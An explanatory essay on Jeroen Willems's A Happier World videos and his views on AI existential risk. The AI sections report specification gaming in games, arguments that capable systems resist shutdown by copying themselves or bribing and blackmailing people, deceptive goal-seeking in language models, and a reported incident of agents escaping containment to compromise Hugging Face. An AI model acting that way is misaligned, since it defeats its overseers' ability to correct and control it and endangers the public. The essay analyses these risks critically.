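# Jeroen Willems's A Happier World videos on AI existential risk

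## Jeroen Willems and the channel A Happier World

Jeroen Willems is a Brussels-based video maker who runs A Happier World, a small YouTube channel about ideas from effective altruism. Since November 2020 the channel has covered global health, poverty, farmed animals, climate change, pandemics, moral philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). A modest share of its content is about AI. It covers AI most fully in one part of a January 2023 video on threats to humanity, after the parts on nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

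Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use "reason and evidence to help others as much as possible", in the words of *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute podcast page about the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the movement. When members ask where their time or money would do the most good, some settle on malaria, others on factory farming, and others on the risk that humanity destroys itself. This is why A Happier World covers both mosquitoes and superintelligent machines.

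### From organizer to video maker

Willems outlines his career in *A Happier World (YouTube channel) is seeking funding*, an April 2024 post on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. He has been active in EA Belgium and EA Brussels since 2016. In 2020 he took a master's degree in audiovisual arts, specializing in television, at the Brussels school RITCS, where he learned to direct, write scripts, film and edit. He released the first A Happier World video that November as part of his master's project.

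Willems was an organizer before he was a YouTuber, and he has remained one. On the forum he describes himself as a volunteer organizer at EA Belgium and a YouTuber, and he posts both new videos and notices for socials, a picnic and a discussion group on animal welfare. In March 2025 he published an analysis of two Belgian summer retreats.

For the degree, Willems had to devise a video series and make one episode of it. He chose to cover engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a pathogen altered in a laboratory, and how to prevent them. When he shared Happier World's *The Next Pandemic Could Be Worse, What Can We Do?* on the forum in December 2020, he said he had first gone over the script with people who had written on the topic because he was worried about infohazards, true information that could help someone do harm. He had also made a longer cut with a short pitch for effective altruism,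 but dropped the pitch because it added little to the video's central claims.

Viewers on the forum liked the video but had reservations. One thought an interviewee, Michael Montague, gave a thin argument for why an extinction-level pandemic is unlikely, and asked whether an attacker could keep engineering pathogens until one worked. Another wanted a source for a line about Al Qaeda and bioterrorism, and suggested publishing a document of sources alongside each video. Both complaints stem from how little room a video of under fifteen minutes has to show its evidence.

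### Existential risk, longtermism and AGI

Three terms recur on the channel whenever AI comes up, and the videos define each of them in plain words.

The first is existential risk. A Happier World's *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* takes its definition from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that wipes out all of humanity or destroys its long-term potential, for instance by making it impossible to rebuild civilization or guaranteeing a future dystopia.

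A later episode, *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, shows why the second half of that definition matters. Willems and his co-writer imagine a disaster that leaves 80 million people alive, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. The survivors would still have machines, tools, buildings and recorded knowledge, and probably some engineers, chemists and people who know how to farm. They conclude that humanity would probably recover, though it could take centuries and would be much harder if the easily accessible coal had run out. On Ord's definition, a catastrophe of that size would be horrible but not existential, provided the survivors could rebuild. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be existential even if nobody died in its creation. Haydn Belfield, who had a book chapter on the subject in press, commented under the post that he thought failure to recover was unlikely, though possible, and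 that it was more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A Happier World breaks the case for it into three claims: future people matter, there may be trillions of them, and people today can have a positive effect on them. The channel's video *Should We Help Future People?* illustrates the second claim with sand. Each grain stands for ten million people, so everyone alive today takes 795 grains and everyone who has ever lived takes 10,900. By a rough estimate from the website Our World in Data, a hundred trillion people could live over the next 800,000 years, and they would take ten million grains.

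The script illustrates the first claim with a piece of broken glass that a hiker drops on a path. Somebody will step on it, and the cut will hurt just as much in a hundred years as it would next month. The third claim is the shakiest, and the script contains a partial concession on this point: spending some time and money on easier present problems still makes sense because effects on the distant future are so difficult to estimate.

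The threats video defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "that can do anything a human can do". Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks, so a program that beats every human at chess cannot treat cancer. A Happier World made the same distinction in an October 2022 episode, which described all existing AI as narrow. The definition of AGI sets a high bar, but it concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without being conscious or having a body.

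### The catalogue

Willems aims the channel at people aged 16 to 35 who are interested in science and in improving other people's lives. By April 2024 he had made 14 long videos, and 26 short ones for TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts.

The early long videos stay close to the movement's traditional charitable causes. According to the dates on the EA Forum's *Video* page, Willems followed the pandemic video with one on mosquitoes in July 2021 and one on helping the world's poorest people in October 2021. *How To Help Farmed Animals Without Going Vegan* came next. In April 2022 he replied to Kurzgesagt, a very large animated science channel he admires, with a video on how viewers can fight climate change.

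Half of the 14 long videos form a series summarizing some of the chapters of *What We Owe The Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill arguing for longtermism. Willems posted the first video on the day the book came out, in the late summer of 2022. He hoped to publish one a week, but the seven episodes took about seven months.

The videos make up an argument when watched in order. After the sand and the broken glass, A Happier World told the story of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery by living in a cave, boycotting everything enslaved people had produced and standing barefoot in the snow outside a Quaker meeting. Between 1681 and 1705, about 70 percent of the leaders of the Quakers' yearly meeting enslaved people; some 75 years later, 10 percent did. Lay's story is meant to show that a society's values can change and that a few stubborn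 people may help change them.

The third episode covers the opposite case, in which values stop changing. Value lock-in means that one set of values wins out over the others and stays in place for a very long time. The script's example is Confucianism, which began as one of many competing schools in ancient China and then served successive dynasties until 1912. MacAskill says a future lock-in could happen through a world government, the colonization of space, or powerful AI.

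The next video covers threats to humanity. Unlike the others, it draws more on Ord's book than on MacAskill's, though Willems counts it as part of the series. The episode on collapse follows, and then *Will Technology Keep Progressing?*, which is about stagnation. In its example, a typical American farmer of the 1870s who woke up fifty years later, and again after another fifty, would find daily life transformed each time. A third jump, into the 2020s, would bring smartphones and the internet but little else. (A commenter on the Progress Forum, where Willems also posted the episode, objected that one smartphone replaces many older devices, and that mRNA vaccines, LEDs and solar panels are progress too.) The worry is that each doubling of technological advancement takes four times the research effort of the one before, while the number of possible researchers is limited.

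In the last episode, the presenter compares planning for the future to packing for an uncharted jungle and presents MacAskill's test for choosing between actions: how much difference they make, how long the effects last, and whether someone else would have done the same anyway.

| Posted to the EA Forum | Subject of the episode | Does AI come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2022 | Caring about future people | No |
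| Autumn 2022 or shortly before | Benjamin Lay and moral change | No |
| 27 October 2022 | Value lock-in | Yes, as one route to lock-in |
| 31 January 2023 | Threats to humanity | Yes, at length |
| 16 February 2023 | Collapse and recovery | No |
| 9 March 2023 | Technological stagnation | Yes, briefly |
| 2 April 2023 | Taking action | Yes, in a sentence on extinction threats |

Willems ended the series fairly lukewarm about the book. He liked it, thought it well researched and agreed with the three claims of longtermism, but he doubted that people can do much about most of what MacAskill discusses, apart from preventing extinction. He told viewers he "would still rather work on solving global poverty and helping farmed animals" than on stagnation or value lock-in. He preferred *The Precipice*, which covers only existential threats and gives several reasons to care about them, some of which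 don't depend on concern for people not yet born. His other videos fit these preferences rather well.

### How Willems makes a video

In 2024 Willems was writing, hosting, filming and editing the videos himself. He had not always appeared on screen. One commenter thought the voice in the pandemic video was a professional narrator's, and another commented under the October 2022 lock-in episode that they were glad he had "come on camera".

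Most of the scripts open with a story or a scene. Besides Lay and the farmer, examples include the Black Death at the start of the collapse episode and, in the threats video, a black bear that climbed an airbase fence in 1962 and nearly caused nuclear-armed American jets to take off. The videos also spend a good deal of time on solutions. The long videos averaged between eleven and twelve minutes, according to the 2024 appeal. In the same appeal, Willems wrote that he had at first looked for the most important topics and tried to explain them concisely, but was now putting engagement first, with more storytelling and subjects that look good on camera. This approach puts topics such as AI alignment at a disadvantage because they offer very little to film.

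The forum posts for the book series include a full transcript, with an asterisk wherever the script relies on a source and a warning that the wording may differ slightly from the finished video. This is close to what the commenter on the first video had asked for. At the end of the threats video, the makers admit they have probably got some things wrong and ask viewers to point out mistakes in the comments.

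Not every sentence in the videos is Willems's own. Sarah Emminghaus helped write all seven scripts of the book series, and he thanks her in each post. The threats video also has two co-hosts, Yusuf and Chelsea Parks. Yusuf probably presents its section on AI, because the presenter mentions "my personal channel, Leveller" and the closing credits recommend Yusuf's YouTube channel. That section is therefore good evidence of what A Happier World chose to tell its viewers about AI, but weaker evidence of what Willems himself believes.

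### After the book series

In August 2023 A Happier World released a video on sentientism, the view that every being able to feel pleasure or pain deserves moral consideration. It includes interviews that Willems recorded in June 2022 with the philosopher Peter Singer, the sentientism advocate Jamie Woodhouse and the wild animal welfare researcher Luke Hecht. Most of the video is about animals, but a short passage near the end is about whether machines might one day be conscious.

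A video on the global fight against lead poisoning followed in December 2023. Willems presented it as the model for his new story-led approach and said it had received the most positive feedback of any of his videos so far. In January 2024 he began work on another, about testing wastewater for new pathogens as an early warning of pandemics, an idea he had already recommended in the threats video. It took him two years, with breaks of several months. The video returns to the subject of the channel's first video and features Jeff Kaufman and Will Bradshaw of the monitoring group SecureBio Detection.

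Viewers of both the threats video and the sentientism video heard that more on AI was coming. *A Happier World videos and transcripts*, Willems's forum list of his videos, has twelve entries up to April 2023, none of them wholly about AI. Adding the videos on sentientism and lead poisoning brings the total to fourteen, the number of long videos Willems reported a year later, so it is unlikely that a long video on AI from those years is missing. The wastewater video does not change this conclusion. Willems did not give most of his short videos their own forum posts, so one or more of those could be about AI.

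## The argument about AI in "What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?"

The threats video opens with asteroids and other natural risks, which most viewers know from films, and deals briefly with climate change. It then gives nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI a part each, followed by a short part on war between great powers. The AI part is the longest. Before it begins, the video mentions examples such as two disaster films from 1998 and a flu virus that probably leaked from a laboratory, and viewers get used to hearing Toby Ord's estimate of each risk.

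The presenter of the AI part, probably the co-host Yusuf, argues that people who build AI often fail to specify what they really want, which can be funny in a game but is more serious on social media. The presenter adds that AI will become far more capable and that a capable system will have reasons to resist correction, so a badly chosen goal could one day lead to a mistake that nobody can undo. Each step is defensible in some form, but the script states several more strongly than the evidence allows.

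### From Tetris to the alignment problem

The programmer Tom Murphy trained an AI to score as many points as possible in old Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game, which kept it from losing. Another AI, built for a boat-racing game, never finished the race because it found that it could raise its score forever by circling over some bonus items.

Both are examples of specification gaming, in which an AI reaches its stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. The presenter doesn't use the term but explains the idea well. The boat's programmers wanted a good racer but used points as a stand-in for good racing, so the system became very good at getting points. The presenter then turns to the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI systems do what people actually want.

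The games show that skill doesn't close the gap between the stated goal and the intended one. A better player of the boat game would only circle more efficiently. But these failures are far from catastrophic, since anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see what has gone wrong and change the scoring. Such errors may become rarer as AI improves, because a smarter system might understand its instructions better, but rarer errors can still do more harm in total if each one is worse and nobody can reverse it. The presenter makes roughly this point later, saying that people can fix today's weaker systems after the fact or turn them off. Much depends on whether people will still be able to do so as systems become more capable.

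### Social media as a present-day case

The presenter first discusses Facebook and YouTube. The companies use algorithms to recommend content and optimise them for clicks, watch time and retention because these bring in advertising revenue. The goal is the same whether a video informs or radicalises its viewer.

The example is good up to this point, but the script adds that the algorithms are "making us miserable". A Happier World tells viewers that self-harm and suicide among young girls have risen since around 2011, when companies began to use such recommenders heavily, and that depression, polarisation and votes for extremist parties have risen too. This is the weakest step in the AI part. Trends that begin at about the same time can be unrelated, and much else changed for teenagers in those years, including the spread of smartphones. Even if social media did the damage, the recommender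 may not be the cause, since cruel messages and lost sleep would hurt just as much with a chronological feed. A causal claim needs something like a comparison between people who use the algorithm and similar people who don't, but the script mainly offers timing.

The example also differs from the boat race because the boat's programmers were unhappy with the result, whereas the recommenders made their owners a lot of money. This looks more like a conflict of interest between a business and its customers than a machine escaping its designers' control. The example still works if the system is supposed to serve users' wishes too. It then doesn't depend on a claim about self-harm, only on a gap between what people click on and what they would choose on reflection, which most people with a phone can confirm for themselves.

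AI researchers take this sort of harm seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Of those asked, 86 percent thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion. The scenario in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" ranked seventh of eleven.

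### Progress towards general AI

The video's two examples of AI progress are dated. One is DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI presented in April 2022. The other is Gato, a DeepMind program that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The script calls Gato the most general AI software to date, and the writers admit they have had trouble keeping up. The video doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched two months before the video appeared on the EA Forum.

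In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It takes much less imagination to get from these models to a worry about AI agents that act in the world than it did to get there from Gato.

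For dates, the presenter relies on Metaculus, a website where hundreds of people forecast specific events. Its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI system by 2027 and general AI around 2040, and the presenter remarks that both dates had been getting closer. Grace and colleagues note that the Metaculus median for general AI continued to fall, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Researchers also shortened their forecasts. In 2022 their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a year later the date was 2047. The script's claim that many researchers saw a good chance of this within a few decades was therefore fair.

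Other forecasters expect AGI later. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record at forecasting) gave 2047. Under their strict definition, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by early May.

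The script never defines "weakly general", so the 2027 date is hard to check. But anyone who counted Gato as a step toward weakly general AI would struggle to argue that the models of 2026 don't qualify.

### Why a capable system might resist shutdown

The presenter gives two reasons why people might fail to stop a powerful system. The mundane but plausible one is that they might depend on it, as they depend on the internet. The other is that the system might prevent them from doing so, for instance by leaving thousands of copies of itself online, ready to start up again.

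The second reason rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The presenter stresses that this requires no consciousness or will to live, and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so a plan that includes disabling the off switch may succeed slightly more often than one that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

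The script then overstates the argument by claiming that "any sufficiently intelligent system" will do such things because they will "always" help with the task. They won't always help, since a robot with a ten-minute errand gains little from power, and a fight with its owner could easily stop it from getting the coffee. A system whose task includes stopping on request gains nothing by refusing. A more careful claim is that a system has reason to keep control under many goals, if it pursues them single-mindedly, over a long time and with a real chance of winning. This is still alarming, since one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But it leaves open whether people will build such systems, which depends on engineering and business as much as on logic.

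Ord has published a similar criticism. When he wrote his book, the leading work on AGI involved game-playing agents trained to beat an opponent. About four years after the book came out, he said in *The Precipice Revisited* that the classic scenario he had focused on "doesn't directly apply" to language models, because they learn from text and are not inherently agents. He did expect people to be able to make powerful agents out of them. By November 2025, according to the podcast summary in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he was describing goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour in such models and attributing it to reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

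In the summer of 2026, after the video's release, OpenAI agents left the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused some development of new models. The incident is good evidence that agents can cross boundaries set by their makers and do damage outside them. It is weaker evidence that agents would resist being shut down, because breaking out is different from refusing to stop, and the company could still respond.

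The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues took a more doubtful view than the one in the script. The median respondent gave only one of eleven traits, taking actions to attain power, a less than even chance of appearing in some leading AI systems by 2043. The survey took place in 2023, before most of the recent work on agents.

### Curing cancer by killing everyone

The video gives three hypothetical examples of what a powerful AI system with a bad goal might do. One system is told to reverse climate change, and its experiments ruin the atmosphere in some other way. Another eliminates cancer by killing all humans. A third, whose job is to grow a company, seizes all of Earth's resources.

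The cancer example is the most memorable, but it has aged the worst because it requires a machine that is brilliant at biology yet very bad at understanding English. Ord points out that language models were trained on something like a trillion words of human writing, probably including more academic ethics than he has read. He thinks the problem for developers is now making AI care about human values, rather than giving it enough information about them. The worry remains, since a system could interpret its users correctly and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. The company example doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, because the owners really did want profit.

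The presenter argues that a much smarter system would find ways around any rules its designers added. If they forbid it to kill humans, it might build another AI to do the killing, and if they forbid that too, it might bribe or blackmail people. Each rule blocks one method without changing the goal behind it. This argument is convincing for a system that treats rules as obstacles, but less so for one whose learned goals include what the rules protect. The presenter doesn't argue that such a system is impossible, only that nobody yet knows how to build it. That claim has held up. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

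### What the experts think

The presenter mentions that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Alan Turing all worried about misaligned AI, and gives Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. The presenter adds that "many AI experts" put the risk "much, much higher", some at 50 percent or more. Earlier, in the part on nuclear war, the presenter points out that Ord is just one person and checks his estimate against the Metaculus crowd's, but for AI the comparison is with experts the video doesn't name.

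Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. This was half of Ord's estimate in both years. The mean fell from 14 percent to 9 percent, but 48 percent of respondents in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023 gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

One of the 2023 questions was directly about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was again 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent. A mean that far above the median implies that some people gave very high answers. So there are experts at 50 percent, and in a field of thousands they might even count as many. But viewers would reasonably conclude that Ord's estimate is on the low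 side of expert opinion, when it is twice the median.

Figures around 50 percent are easier to find among people who already care about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer before a public event at Harvard was between 40 and 60 percent. The audience had chosen to come, and the question was worded slightly differently.

Forecasters gave much lower numbers. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarize, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 percent named existential risk and 11 percent named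 malicious use. The other 97 percent may also worry about existential risk, because a researcher can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about misuse.

The presenter concludes that caution is prudent because experts disagree, and that it would be foolish to assume all will be fine based on "a small portion of expert opinion". But 68 percent of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so the advice holds even though the presenter understates how many experts are optimistic.

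Since then, more people in the field have voiced alarm. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Individual public statements can't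 replace a survey, but the phrase "many AI experts" would be easier to defend today.

The video calls for more safety researchers, of whom it counted fewer than a thousand. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number of signatories gives some idea of how far concern has spread inside these companies.

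The presenter ends the AI part by granting that it might sound like "crazy talk" and that a short video can't do the subject justice. The presenter recommends Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and Russell's *Human Compatible* for further reading, and Robert Miles's YouTube channel for "more rigorous versions of the arguments".

### One in six, and the plane

The video returns to Ord's estimates at the end. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together, 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from AI. His total, which includes some other risks, is 1 in 6.

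On these figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. The video also cites Metaculus forecasters who see a 10 percent chance of full-blown nuclear war before 2070, which is consistent with Ord's estimate if he thinks only about one such war in a hundred would permanently destroy humanity's potential. He does think that outcome very unlikely, and says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction. He also says that nuclear risk has risen since the book came out, while climate risk has fallen.

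If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. Ord's total leaves a 5 in 6 chance of getting through the century. Dividing this by the 9 in 10 chance of surviving AI gives about 0.926, so the other risks together come to roughly 7.4 percent, or 1 in 14. Including AI more than doubles the total, to 1 in 6. Replacing Ord's estimate of AI risk with other people's shows how much the total depends on it.

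| Source of the AI estimate | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts "closer to 50%", in the video | 50% | 54% |
| Ord | 10% | 17% |
| Median researcher, in Grace and colleagues | 5% | 12% |
| Median AI expert, in Karger and colleagues | 3% | 10% |
| Median superforecaster, in Karger and colleagues | 0.38% | 8% |

The table is rough. Some of the estimates cover extinction alone, or a slightly different period, and the risks aren't independent, since a great-power war could make an AI disaster more likely. The inputs also vary widely in quality. NASA has counted large asteroids, so the video can give the odds of a hit by one between 1 and 10 kilometres wide as 1 in 120,000, but there is no similar count to use for misaligned superintelligence. Ord warned readers of his book not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise, and said they were meant to show the right order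 of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes. The post adds that people may anchor on them too strongly. The video uses "roughly" several times but doesn't include the full warning.

The host then asks whether viewers would board a plane with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, a question meant for anyone who finds 1 in 6 far too high. The comparison makes small probabilities feel as serious as they should when the loss is total. It also makes the risk seem more immediate, because a flight lasts a few hours, while 1 in 100 over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Ord's 1 in 6 is about 1 in 550 a year. A passenger can also choose not to fly, whereas everyone is already exposed to asteroids and nuclear weapons. For those risks, the useful question is how much to spend on reducing them, which the comparison doesn't help answer.

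The plane analogy fits AI rather better, because companies and governments can still decide what to build and how fast. But the host applies it to the total risk, which by Ord's other estimates would stay well above 1 in 100 even if the risk from AI were zero. A viewer who rejects everything in the AI part would therefore still have a reason to consider the risk too high.

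## AI in the other videos, and Willems's own views

Three other episodes of the book series touch on AI, each in a few sentences. In two, Willems and his co-writer Sarah Emminghaus mostly retell MacAskill, and in the last Willems gives his own opinion of the book. His comments on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, are a better guide to his views, though people write such comments quickly and they deserve less weight than a considered essay.

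### Value lock-in

In "What is value lock-in?", A Happier World calls powerful AI "perhaps the scariest" of MacAskill's three routes to lock-in. The presenter says that once AI exceeds human abilities in every domain, there is a massive risk that bad values become permanent, perhaps because the AI somehow imposes them on people. The presenter doesn't say how the AI would do this, and gives only one present-day example, social media algorithms, without explaining it. The presenter then admits that the makers aren't sure any of this would happen and that it "sounds a bit ridiculous".

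The idea sounds less ridiculous with a mechanism, and the history in the episode suggests one. In 221 BC the Qin conquered China and cracked down on every rival to legalism, a doctrine of heavy punishment and a strong state. Legalism seemed to have won, but the dynasty fell fifteen years later. Regimes like this lose power because rulers die, heirs quarrel and soldiers desert. A government whose officials and soldiers were AI systems would have fewer of these problems. A digital dictator could even live forever, as the blogger Robins notes in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). Robins isn't very worried, because a ruler with unlimited wealth would have little left to fight over. He grants that wealth wouldn't satisfy a religious zealot, but thinks zealots are unlikely to run a leading AI lab.

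The episode recommends free speech and more open borders, so that people can move to countries whose values they prefer. Willems and Emminghaus also like "ideological charter cities", autonomous communities where Marxists, environmentalists or anarchists could try out their own laws. Their model is Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1979 and where average income grew two-hundredfold in forty years. They also want people to practise reason, reflection and empathy. They acknowledge the paradox that keeping values open means locking in values like these, and say they are happy to accept that. This seems reasonable, since a society that protects open debate can still change its mind about nearly everything else.

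These remedies have little to do with AI. Charter cities and open borders help when people can choose between places with different values. If an AI system imposed one set of values on the whole world, people would have nowhere else to go. Preventing that would take progress on the alignment problem and a way to stop a small group from controlling the most powerful systems.

### AI as a cure for stagnation

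"Will Technology Keep Progressing?" presents AI as a possible solution to slowing technological progress. A Happier World asks viewers to imagine that ten years of research doubles the level of technology. Each doubling takes four times the effort of the one before, so with a constant number of researchers, the next four take 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 years. Technology therefore reaches 32 times its starting level only after 3,410 years. In general, *n* doublings take 10 × (4ⁿ − 1) / 3 years, so technology grows roughly with the square root of time.

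To keep doubling technology every ten years, the world would have to quadruple its research effort every decade, or increase it by about 15 percent a year. If one person in a thousand does research today and the population stays level, everyone alive would have to be a researcher in fifty years, because five quadruplings multiply the number of researchers by 1,024. The video cites a UN projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

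The presenter says progress might continue at the pace of the past two centuries, or even speed up, if smarter-than-human robots did the research, since birth rates don't limit the number of machines. The presenter adds that superintelligent AI comes with "a big risk" and refers viewers to the threats video, but doesn't weigh the risk against the benefit.

The series contains enough numbers to compare the risk of stagnation with the risk from AI. The presenter says that stagnation is dangerous because it leaves humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. On Ord's estimates, all the risks other than AI come to about 7.4 percent a century. Over two centuries, that adds up to about 14 percent, more than his 10 percent for AI. So if powerful AI ended the other risks, building it would be safer than two centuries of stagnation. But a ten-year delay would add less than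 one percentage point of risk, and would be worth it if the time were used to cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 9. The danger of stagnation is therefore a reason to build powerful AI eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry.

### Willems's verdict on the book

In the review that closes "Can We Positively Impact The Future?", Willems puts preventing extinction first, naming pandemics and AI as threats. He says they are frightening enough for people alive today, though he admits that longtermism makes the case stronger. The arithmetic supports him, since with about eight billion people alive, even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

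He prioritizes poverty and farmed animals over lock-in and stagnation because he considers them more tractable, meaning that extra work on them is more likely to make a difference. He doesn't compare them with AI in the same way.

The ranking is hard to reconcile with the lock-in episode. If AI is the scariest route to lock-in, keeping AI under human control helps prevent both lock-in and extinction. Willems treats the two as separate causes, and a comment he wrote two years later may explain why.

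### Anthropic and the race to AGI

On 8 March 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Core views on AI safety*, its case for working on the technology it worries about. It argued that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, and said it wanted to learn by experimenting on advanced models. Willems replied on LessWrong, probably soon afterwards. He thanked the company for explaining its thinking, and said that people trying to do good should look for actions with high expected value and a low potential downside. He could imagine Anthropic meeting the first condition, but was very worried that by joining the race to AGI it might increase p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

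As an example, he pointed to a comment by a user called habryka, who suspected that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because its employees had heard about Claude before Claude was released. Habryka was only about 30 percent confident in this.

Willems's rule requires a low downside as well as high expected value. Expected value already includes the bad outcomes, so the rule gives them extra weight. That makes sense when the harm would be permanent and the people doing the calculation have a stake in the answer. But staying out of the race also has a downside if less careful companies then lead it. The disagreement is over how much Anthropic speeds up the race, which Willems worried about and habryka estimated with a guess.

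An Anthropic researcher wrote in the thread that colleagues' views averaged out to a close to even spread over optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and that a one in three chance of the pessimistic scenario was "absolutely terrifying". Another commenter replied that scaling up quickly may be fine in an optimistic scenario but is very risky in a pessimistic one, and that Anthropic seemed to be planning mainly for the optimistic one.

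Besides criticizing one company, Willems wrote that he was "extremely worried" that the EA and LessWrong community had "so far only increased AI risk". This is a harsh thing for an EA organizer to write, and he didn't discuss what the community's safety research had achieved.

In an undated comment on LessWrong, Willems asked whether wanting to reduce p(doom) was a good reason not to invest in AI capabilities. He uses Claude and has posted the long list of standing instructions he gives it.

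### The quick take on Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, to found Mechanize, which launched on 17 April 2025 according to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). They planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help AI automate the whole economy.

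The next day Willems posted a quick take, a short informal post, on the EA Forum. He feared another Anthropic, meaning a company whose founders have ties to EA and that ends up advancing AI capabilities. He had already written to the founders on X, asking them to explain in detail why they thought their approach was net positive and low risk, and suggesting an open debate on the forum. He said he lacked the energy and expertise to pursue it and hoped others would, without attacking the founders personally. He also asked whether he was overreacting.

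An Anthropic employee replied that the two cases weren't very similar, because Anthropic's founders had the explicitly altruistic aim of making AI go well, whereas Mechanize seemed to make hardly any altruistic claims. Willems agreed that this was an important distinction. It makes Mechanize's motives look worse, but it doesn't address his original worry about Anthropic, which was about the effects of the race.

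Another commenter asked which concerns the founders could have missed, since they had been part of the AI safety debate for years and few people had been as active on the forum as Barnett. Willems granted the point but asked "what other tool do we have than our voice?" He could see how Barnett had arrived at his views, but was puzzled that anyone could be confident enough to act on them when the stakes were so high. He suggested that critics could perhaps encourage the founders to take moral uncertainty seriously instead of trying to change their values. He gave himself as an example, saying that he leans towards hedonic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the best balance of pleasure over pain, but often falls back on common-sense morality because he isn't certain enough of utilitarianism.

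Founders who expect great wealth from automation could answer that delay would also harm everyone who would otherwise have been richer or healthier. But they could still automate the economy later if caution proved unnecessary, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. Willems's argument therefore works against people who accept that catastrophe is a real possibility, but less well against those who think AGI is far off. Another commenter pointed out that one Mechanize founder had recently put AGI 30 to 40 years away.

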